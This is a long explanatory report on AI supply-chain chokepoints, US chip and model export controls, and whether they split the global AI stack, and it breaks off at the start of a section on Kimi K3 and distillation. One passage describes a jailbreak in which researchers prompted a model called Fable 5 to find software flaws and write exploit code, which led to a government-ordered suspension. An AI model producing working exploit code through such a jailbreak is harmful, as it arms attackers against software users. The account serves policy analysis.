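# Will using compute and model-access chokepoints to control AI fragment the global AI stack?

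## What are the chokepoints in AI, and what would count as fragmentation?

Advanced AI depends on a long supply chain, and several steps in it have very few suppliers. Training a large model requires thousands of specialised chips, memory to feed them data, a data centre to house them and software to run them. The chips are made in factories, which depend on the companies that build chipmaking machines. These layers, with the models and applications on top, make up the AI stack. A layer is a chokepoint when few suppliers control it and their customers cannot quickly replace them.

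Governments now use chokepoints as policy tools. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. China has restricted exports of minerals that the electronics industry needs. Proposals for international oversight of AI often focus on the same scarce chips. Each use of a chokepoint gives the countries it targets a reason to build a parallel stack, meaning layers of their own that don't depend on the dominant suppliers. Whether they can do so depends on how hard each layer is to replace, which varies enormously between layers.

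### The layers, from the machines up

Chipmaking relies on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, has developed commercial machines that use it. An older type, the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, focuses its light through a layer of water. With repeated exposures, it can print chips of the 7-nanometre generation, which the leading factories first produced in 2018. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025, so a rival would have to reproduce a network of specialist firms.

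Using ASML's history as a yardstick, Low and colleagues estimate that commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV machines will arrive in the mid 2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. They acknowledge that one company's history is a thin base for a forecast. Others are more optimistic, including Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who expects fully Chinese DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The two views are closer than they look, because ASML took 13 years, from 2006 to 2019, to get from its first pre-commercial EUV machines to commercial production with them.

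Recent news makes the DUV date somewhat earlier and leaves the EUV date about where it was. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese programme at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. In EUV, a Shanghai start-up has shown a prototype light source and promises a commercial version in three to five years. The experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade.

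Chinese firms are gaining ground in the other chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group's survey of the AI stack, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, finds that foreign firms still hold about three quarters of China's equipment market. But their sales there have slipped since mid-2024, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown at 36% a year. The United States and its partners still control the software for designing chips.

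Most AI chip designers own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry (a contract chipmaker), usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4%. Those shares include older kinds of chip as well as new ones, so they understate TSMC's lead over SMIC in advanced chips. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times what SMIC and Huawei can produce at 7 nanometres.

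TSMC is dominant but not a monopolist. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). A customer on good terms with Washington could therefore move some work elsewhere, if it could find a free production line during the current shortage. A country that cannot buy from ASML has no such option below 7 nanometres, because it must replace ASML's machines before it can replace TSMC.

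High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies dominate the market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives rounded revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. SK hynix had held 58% three months earlier, so the three compete fiercely. This competition doesn't help Chinese buyers, because US rules bar HBM sales to China by all three companies, even though SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean and only Micron is American.

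China's best hope here is CXMT. It had 9% of revenue in DRAM, the wider memory market, in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT's conventional chips are two or three years behind the leaders', and it aimed to start mass-producing HBM3, an older generation of HBM, in 2026. Rhodium Group considers its ability to deliver unproven.

AI accelerators use this memory, and their leading designer is Nvidia, an American company. It shipped six million accelerators of its Blackwell generation in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. AMD, Google and Huawei also design accelerators, so Nvidia's hold rests partly on software. Its programming platform, CUDA, dates from 2007, and much AI code is written for it. Moving one model to another chip is a limited task for a laboratory, but a country that wants all its laboratories to move has to supply compilers,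 libraries, debugging tools and people who know them. It is much harder to predict when a country will have all of these than when it will have a particular machine.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy accelerators in bulk and rent out access to them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15%. That estimate is getting old, but the spending gap has widened. According to Rhodium Group, US firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by ten to one in 2025, up from five to one in 2022 and 2023. Anyone with land, power and money can build a data centre, but the accelerators to fill it still depend on Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers.

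Models are a weaker chokepoint than hardware. The leading developers are a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed theirs by three to fourteen months on Epoch AI's composite score, compared with a gap of a decade or more in lithography. Customers can also switch models far more easily than hardware, and many already use several at once. Some models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines, and no supplier can take it back. Applications, the top layer, have too many makers to form a chokepoint.

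China holds chokepoints of its own at the bottom of the stack. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which goes into the fibre-optic cables that data centres use in large quantities. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes roughly eight years to open. Neither side can therefore cut the other off without harming itself.

The AI supply chain is unusually narrow compared with those of other sensitive technologies. Many of its steps have one to three manufacturers. In the nuclear industry, which Belfield (2024) uses as a comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each of the goods under international export control has between 6 and 59.

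### Watching and denying

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the standard account of how states exploit such positions, which they call "weaponized interdependence". Economic networks tend to concentrate around hubs because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service gains value as more people use it, and the firms at the centre learn fastest. Nobody designs these hubs as tools of state power. One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. Banks created it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. It grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and by then governments could use it as a tool of power.

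A state with authority over a hub may be able to monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use either power, the state needs legal or physical reach over the hub and domestic institutions able to act on it, so it may have one power without the other. The United States and its allies had both powers over SWIFT as long as they agreed. For internet traffic, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but had no institutions for cutting a country off.

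*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network for a "bargaining advantage". That advantage shrinks once the other side finds a substitute.

The AI stack fits this theory unevenly. A chip seller can refuse to sell, but once the chips have shipped, it does not routinely learn what they compute. A cloud company can both deny access and observe use, since it knows who rents its machines and how heavily they use them. So can a developer that runs a model on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer deny access to the model or observe how it is used.

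The difference matters because safety oversight and export controls use a hub differently. Oversight means finding out what advanced AI someone is building, testing it, and being able to require changes or a halt, all of which starts with observation. Export controls work mainly by denying access, which on its own yields little information. If the excluded developer carries on with other chips, outsiders may know less about its work than before.

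Belfield proposes using the threat of denying access to advanced chips to make AI development easier to observe. Developers would notify governments before very large training runs, report on their data centres and share safety test results, and only those that complied could amass large numbers of advanced chips. Between countries, a "Secure Chips Agreement" would let a state import such chips only if an international agency had certified its rules. The scheme assumes that frontier AI will go on needing vast amounts of compute, and Belfield says the case weakens if better algorithms remove that need. It also assumes that those excluded cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.

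### Three purposes that are easy to confuse

People who favour control over AI inputs may have different goals. Some want to prevent dangerous AI, such as models that could help an attacker break into critical software or build a biological weapon. Others want their own country to keep more compute and better models than a rival. Companies want to protect commercial property, including model outputs that a competitor could use for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

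These purposes differ in what a shut-out developer could do to regain access. If the purpose is safety, it could accept tests and inspections, which a careful Chinese laboratory would pass and a reckless American one would not. If the purpose is to protect property, it could stop copying or pay for a licence, and its nationality would not matter. If the purpose is to keep a national lead, it could do nothing, because the control exists to slow its progress.

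Real policies mix these purposes. Rhodium Group reports that after American developers produced models able to find and exploit software flaws on their own, Washington began to set terms for which trusted partners could use them, and shared alarm nudged the American and Chinese governments towards a common approach to gating such models. The same capabilities also strengthened calls in the United States to stop Chinese firms from renting American compute and distilling American models. Someone could consistently support the terms for trusted partners and oppose the restrictions on Chinese firms. The purposes can also support each other, since a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and test with less risk of being overtaken. But defenders of a control that protects a lead have to show in each case that it also improves safety.

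### Three tests of fragmentation

People use "fragmentation" to mean anything from a banned app to a complete separation of technologies. Three questions make the term more exact. Can programs, data and models still move between two systems without major rebuilding? Do the systems depend on the same suppliers? Can the same government or other body set and enforce rules for both? The answers can differ, as three cases show.

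| Case | Work together? | Same suppliers? | Same authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government blocks a foreign website | Yes | Yes | Yes for the network, no for local access |
| A second chip supplier, with portable software | Yes | Only in part | Depends on who governs the supplier |
| A fully separate chip and software line | No, or only with much work | No | No |

The blocked website is the mildest case. Users inside the country lose the site, but the network on both sides of the border keeps the same protocols, equipment and addresses, and the government could lift the block at any time. Setting up a rival to the DNS root, the top of the internet's naming system, would be far more serious.

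For oversight, which government has authority over a chip supplier matters more than whether the same code runs on its chips. Suppose a laboratory moves from Nvidia to AMD, using software that runs on both. This is ordinary diversification, because both designers rely on TSMC, which relies on ASML, and the same American export rules cover both companies. Now suppose the laboratory moves to Huawei instead, with equally portable software. Programs and models still move freely, and an engineer might notice little change, but a government that relied on its power over Nvidia to impose safety rules can no longer impose them on that laboratory in this way.

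A fully separate line, with its own machines, memory, chips and programming tools, fails all three tests at the hardware level. But two countries that share none of these could still exchange open-weight models at the top of the stack, because a model's weights are numbers that engineers can convert to run on a different make of chip.

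## How do governments use chips and cloud access as chokepoints?

The United States has the most extensive controls on AI hardware, and its main instrument is the export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, lists which goods need a licence and for which destinations and customers. Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications, so that policy matters as much as the list. Exporters have a real chance of getting a licence under "case-by-case" review, but almost none under a "presumption of denial".

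China faces the tightest chip rules, which apply to countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan. The same rules apply to Macau.

### From powerful chips to Chinese owners

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and many chipmaking tools. A year later it revised the rules for chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the rules for chipmaking tools in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

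The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped the connection test. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator at the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, and the threshold is lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area.

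The revision also extended the controls to cover buyers based on their ownership. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Previously, the licence requirement depended only on the chips' destination. The change means a Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by opening an office abroad.

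### Goods made outside the United States

TSMC makes most AI accelerators in Taiwan, so export rules that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss nearly all of them. BIS therefore uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to items made abroad if they are made with certain American technology, software or equipment and are going to a destination or customer the rule covers. Practically every AI chip meets the first condition because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software. BIS greatly widened the second in January 2025, when its *AI Diffusion Rule* extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing goods to items going "to any location worldwide". BIS has since scrapped most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* but kept the worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting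 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The United States can require a licence for a chip sale in which no American company takes part, such as when a Taiwanese foundry makes accelerators designed by a Chinese company and ships them to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an early case. BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, and foundries then needed a licence to send them chips. A foundry that ignored the requirement would risk losing its own supply of American tools.

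In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more foreign direct product rules and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory that bind the South Korean makers as well as Micron. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and the associated software.

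The aims of the controls had also widened since 2022. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that BIS now wanted to slow China's work on advanced AI and hinder the growth of "an indigenous semiconductor industry" there. By then, the United States was using its chokepoints partly to hold back a parallel stack it already expected. That complicates any claim that the controls caused the Chinese effort, because some of them were a response to it.

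Chipmaking machines are harder for Washington to control because several key suppliers are in allied countries with their own export laws. The United States has mostly pressed these governments to restrict exports instead of overriding them. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands began requiring licences to export advanced chipmaking tools. The Dutch supplier ASML can still sell less advanced machines to China and expects the country to provide about 20% of its revenue this year (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

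### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025, most of the world could buy AI chips easily. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to change that with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which by default required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier comprised 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan. Buyers there could get chips under an exception to the licence requirement, subject to conditions. For certain transactions, according to JD Supra, the buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips on outside the group, including by renting out access to them. If a shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left. The bottom tier consisted of embargoed countries, which remained barred from buying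 the chips. Every other country was in the middle tier and faced a national quota, although data-centre operators that met security conditions could apply for their own authorisation. The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights.

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted conditions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, those that would "abide by certain safety and security mitigations" were to have the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them. This partly resembles Belfield's proposal to make chips available on conditions, but BIS's conditions mainly concerned protecting chips and weights from theft and diversion. A buyer could meet them without testing whether its models were safe.

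The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated". It complained that BIS claimed to address only the most serious risks at the frontier, yet had imposed worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products. The controls covered consumer and data-centre products, regardless of the buyer's purpose or cluster size, and applied to older chips already in use around the world. SIA's members sell those chips, so they had an obvious interest in opposing the rule, but US partners and allies also protested.

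Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so nobody knows how middle-tier countries would have behaved under a quota. Those countries did learn that the US government had been prepared to ration chips to countries it had no dispute with.

The retreat also left some exporters unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the confusion to the May 2025 announcement that BIS would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS settled the point a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements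 for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement had applied throughout because it predated that rule. Data centres acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

### Older chips for China

The Trump administration also loosened the controls on China itself. Since 15 January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has the processing power of an H100 with more and faster memory. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify.

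The exporter also has to show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and the chips for China will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will amount to no more than half of what customers in the United States have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that restricted parties cannot use the chips remotely;
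- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from the shipment and confirmed its performance.

The exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and military uses remain prohibited. These conditions give officials some information about who will use the chips, which refusing the exports outright would not. But the cap on volume is loose, allowing one H200 to go to China for every two that go to American customers.

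BIS justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes a more specific statement that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning is that a customer who can buy a good American chip has less reason to buy a worse Chinese one, and keeps writing software for Nvidia's platform. American policy has never fully settled on either this view or the one behind the December 2024 controls, that the United States gains more by slowing the Chinese chip industry than by competing with it for Chinese customers.

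The H200 episode hasn't settled the matter either. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion there last quarter.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Exports of the same chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country still faced a presumption of denial, so it was legally easier to export an H200 to Beijing than to a Chinese-owned data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

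### Chips for rent

A Chinese company could avoid export controls on chips by renting computing power over the internet, since no chip then crosses a border. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS ruled in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. A foreign data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence.

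BIS closed most of that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The rule controls the supply of chips rather than the rental of compute. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of compute (more than 12,000,000 TPP in total) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country.

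The limit is small by industry standards. About 760 H100s or H200s reach it, at roughly 15,800 TPP each. About 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP would reach it, and Blackwell chips are more powerful than that, so it takes fewer of them. Nvidia shipped six million Blackwell accelerators in a year, and 570 is less than one ten-thousandth of that number. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for advance certificates from allied buyers was 21 times as high as this limit. Because BIS fixed the limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips with each faster generation unless officials raise it.

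Other parts of the rule make the limit difficult to evade. If operators link data centres to work as one, they must count them together. A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence once the data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if it bought its chips years earlier. US export law usually exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but this control does not. Chip sellers and data centres must also check who owns and controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

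Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Because this threatens their future chip purchases, data centres that expect to keep buying from Nvidia have a strong reason to comply, while those with another supplier have much less. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", which is unsurprising given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

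Under the rule, officials will review licence applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, need no licence, so Chinese companies can keep renting American chips abroad to run an online shop or a video feed. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main subjects to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

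The rule also covers countries through which chips might reach China. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting colleagues, and BIS warns that a country which tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. A South-East Asian government's access to chips therefore now depends partly on how well it enforces American export controls.

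The other part deals with chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. BIS's January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. This matters for a parallel stack because a Chinese designer that cannot use TSMC has to rely on SMIC's much smaller capacity.

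The officials' case for the rule has two parts. A press release from BIS (2026) argues from consistency: if the United States will not ship these chips to China, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies use them from a data centre across the border. The rule itself adds the dangers that officials have in mind, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer networks and disinformation. (It calls all this "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, after an executive order that changed the government's term.)

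Consistency is a good reason to control rented chips like exported ones, because chips do the same work wherever they are. But a cloud company can observe its customers in ways a chip seller cannot, and it loses that ability when a Chinese lab switches from rented chips to Huawei's at home. Much depends on how many licences officials grant and whether they attach safety conditions.

### Enforcement and the defence bill

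These rules reach further on paper than in practice. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Johnson reports that Nvidia's deals with a company called Megaspeed had drawn scrutiny before the November rule came out. The deals were worth a reported $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal at Nvidia, though lawyers had been expecting such a rule for some time.

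Critics think the government has been slow on purpose. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race. Nvidia has meanwhile expanded its compliance work, Dille (2026) reported on 30 November in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. Specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States will have to run Nvidia software that can track the company's processors for government audits.

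Congress may soon take some export-control decisions away from the administration. In July senators moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation in the US-China rivalry. House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include the measures. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The measures had not become law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The details below come from Faisal's account and could change in the final text.

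The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and it covers remote access. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. An administration can now open or close the Chinese market by rewriting its review policy, as it did for the H200. A statutory ban would be harder to trade away in negotiations, and Chinese buyers could plan around it with more confidence. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.

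Of the three, the MATCH Act may matter most for the unity of the stack. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. It would also require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier draft banned servicing outright. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so control over servicing would give Washington leverage over machines that Chinese factories bought years ago, including those that SMIC uses to make chips for Huawei.

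## Can access to models be used as a chokepoint?

Unlike a lithography machine, which eventually stops working if nobody services it, model weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original for as long as its holder has chips to run it on. BIS relied on this in January 2025 when it argued for controlling weights, which thieves could send "anywhere in the world instantaneously".

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can still withdraw access to it. But a competitor that collects enough of the model's answers can use them to train its own model to reproduce some of what the original has learned, a process called distillation. Withholding a model also achieves little once someone else publishes the weights of one nearly as good. Chip controls are also evaded, but using a chip such as the H200 doesn't give a competitor the means to copy it, as using a model can.

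### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added category 4E091 to the US control list, for the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights). It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. 16,000 H100s running at their full rated speed would need 73 days to do that many operations, and longer in practice, because no cluster reaches that speed.

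Sending such weights to any country required a licence, but companies from the 18 top-tier countries were exempt if they stored the weights in facilities that met security standards. For companies from everywhere else, officials were to refuse a licence by default. The control also applied to weights that foreign developers produced with chips under US export law. An Indian company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia hardware could have needed a US licence to send its weights to another country.

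The rule put no new restrictions on using models over the internet, whether through applications or through APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. BIS wanted to keep the weights in guarded places while leaving the services open to customers. It also argued on safety grounds that keeping each new generation of weights at home for a while would give people time to study the risks and develop safeguards before the weights spread.

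Open weights were exempt partly because US export rules generally do not cover published software and technology, as Hogan Lovells notes. A licence requirement would also have done little to control files already on thousands of computers. And BIS wanted to address only the starkest risks at the frontier, where closed models had historically been ahead of open ones, as King & Spalding point out.

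By the same logic, closed weights also needed no licence if the model was less powerful than the best open-weight model. The control therefore covered only closed models at least as powerful as the best open one, and a developer in any country could shrink that group by publishing a better open model. If a Chinese developer had released a strong enough open model, American companies could have exported the weights of any weaker model without a licence.

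That was never tested because, according to Morrison Foerster, 4E091 went unenforced until BIS removed it in November 2026. By then the government had found a faster way to control a model.

### Who may use a model

Developers imposed the first restrictions on customers. Anthropic already barred use of its models in China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate (Daily Tribune, 2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the change to laws in those regions that can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Like BIS's ownership test for chips, the rule excludes a majority Chinese-owned firm in Singapore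 regardless of its conduct.

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it believed the model's capabilities could reshape cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). It offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The twelve founding organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, are all based in the United States. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access.

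There is a good safety case for giving defenders a head start with a tool like Mythos that finds security flaws, but outsiders have to trust that the intentions are good. Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said China needed its own Mythos. His company sells security software to the government, so he had a commercial interest in saying so, but his statement is still a clear example of a restricted model prompting a call for a domestic one.

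### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

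The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told lawmakers the order was based on the government's own evaluation "of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

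Anthropic considered the finding trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreign customers a capability that a Chinese supplier already offered.

Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision in a letter to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security risks proactively. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, some of them abroad.

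The legal basis was shaky. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public comment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies one of the order's two grounds as a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and calls the regulation's use against every foreign person "without precedent". The order also broke with BIS's long-held view that using software on an American server, like renting computing power, is not an export if the user downloads no code, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts.

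Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to a transfer of technology because users might distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct something like that code. Rozenshtein considers the government's case more plausible, at least for dangerous outputs. A control on the weights would have had the strongest legal basis, but it would not have covered ordinary users, who never receive the weights, and it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the fault.

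A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order. On the day Commerce reopened access to Mythos 5, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. It still matters for fragmentation because the order didn't distinguish between allies and adversaries. A hospital in Toronto lost Fable 5 just as a ministry in Moscow would have. The government wanted to prevent misuse, and Anthropic could regain permission by improving a filter, but foreign customers had no concession to offer and nobody to appeal to. American customers lost the model too, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that learns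 to do so could cut off foreigners alone and lose much less business, which would make a future order of this kind easier to issue.

### Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and the company said it beat every rival except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability, according to Quartz (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks might overstate how well the model handles everyday work.

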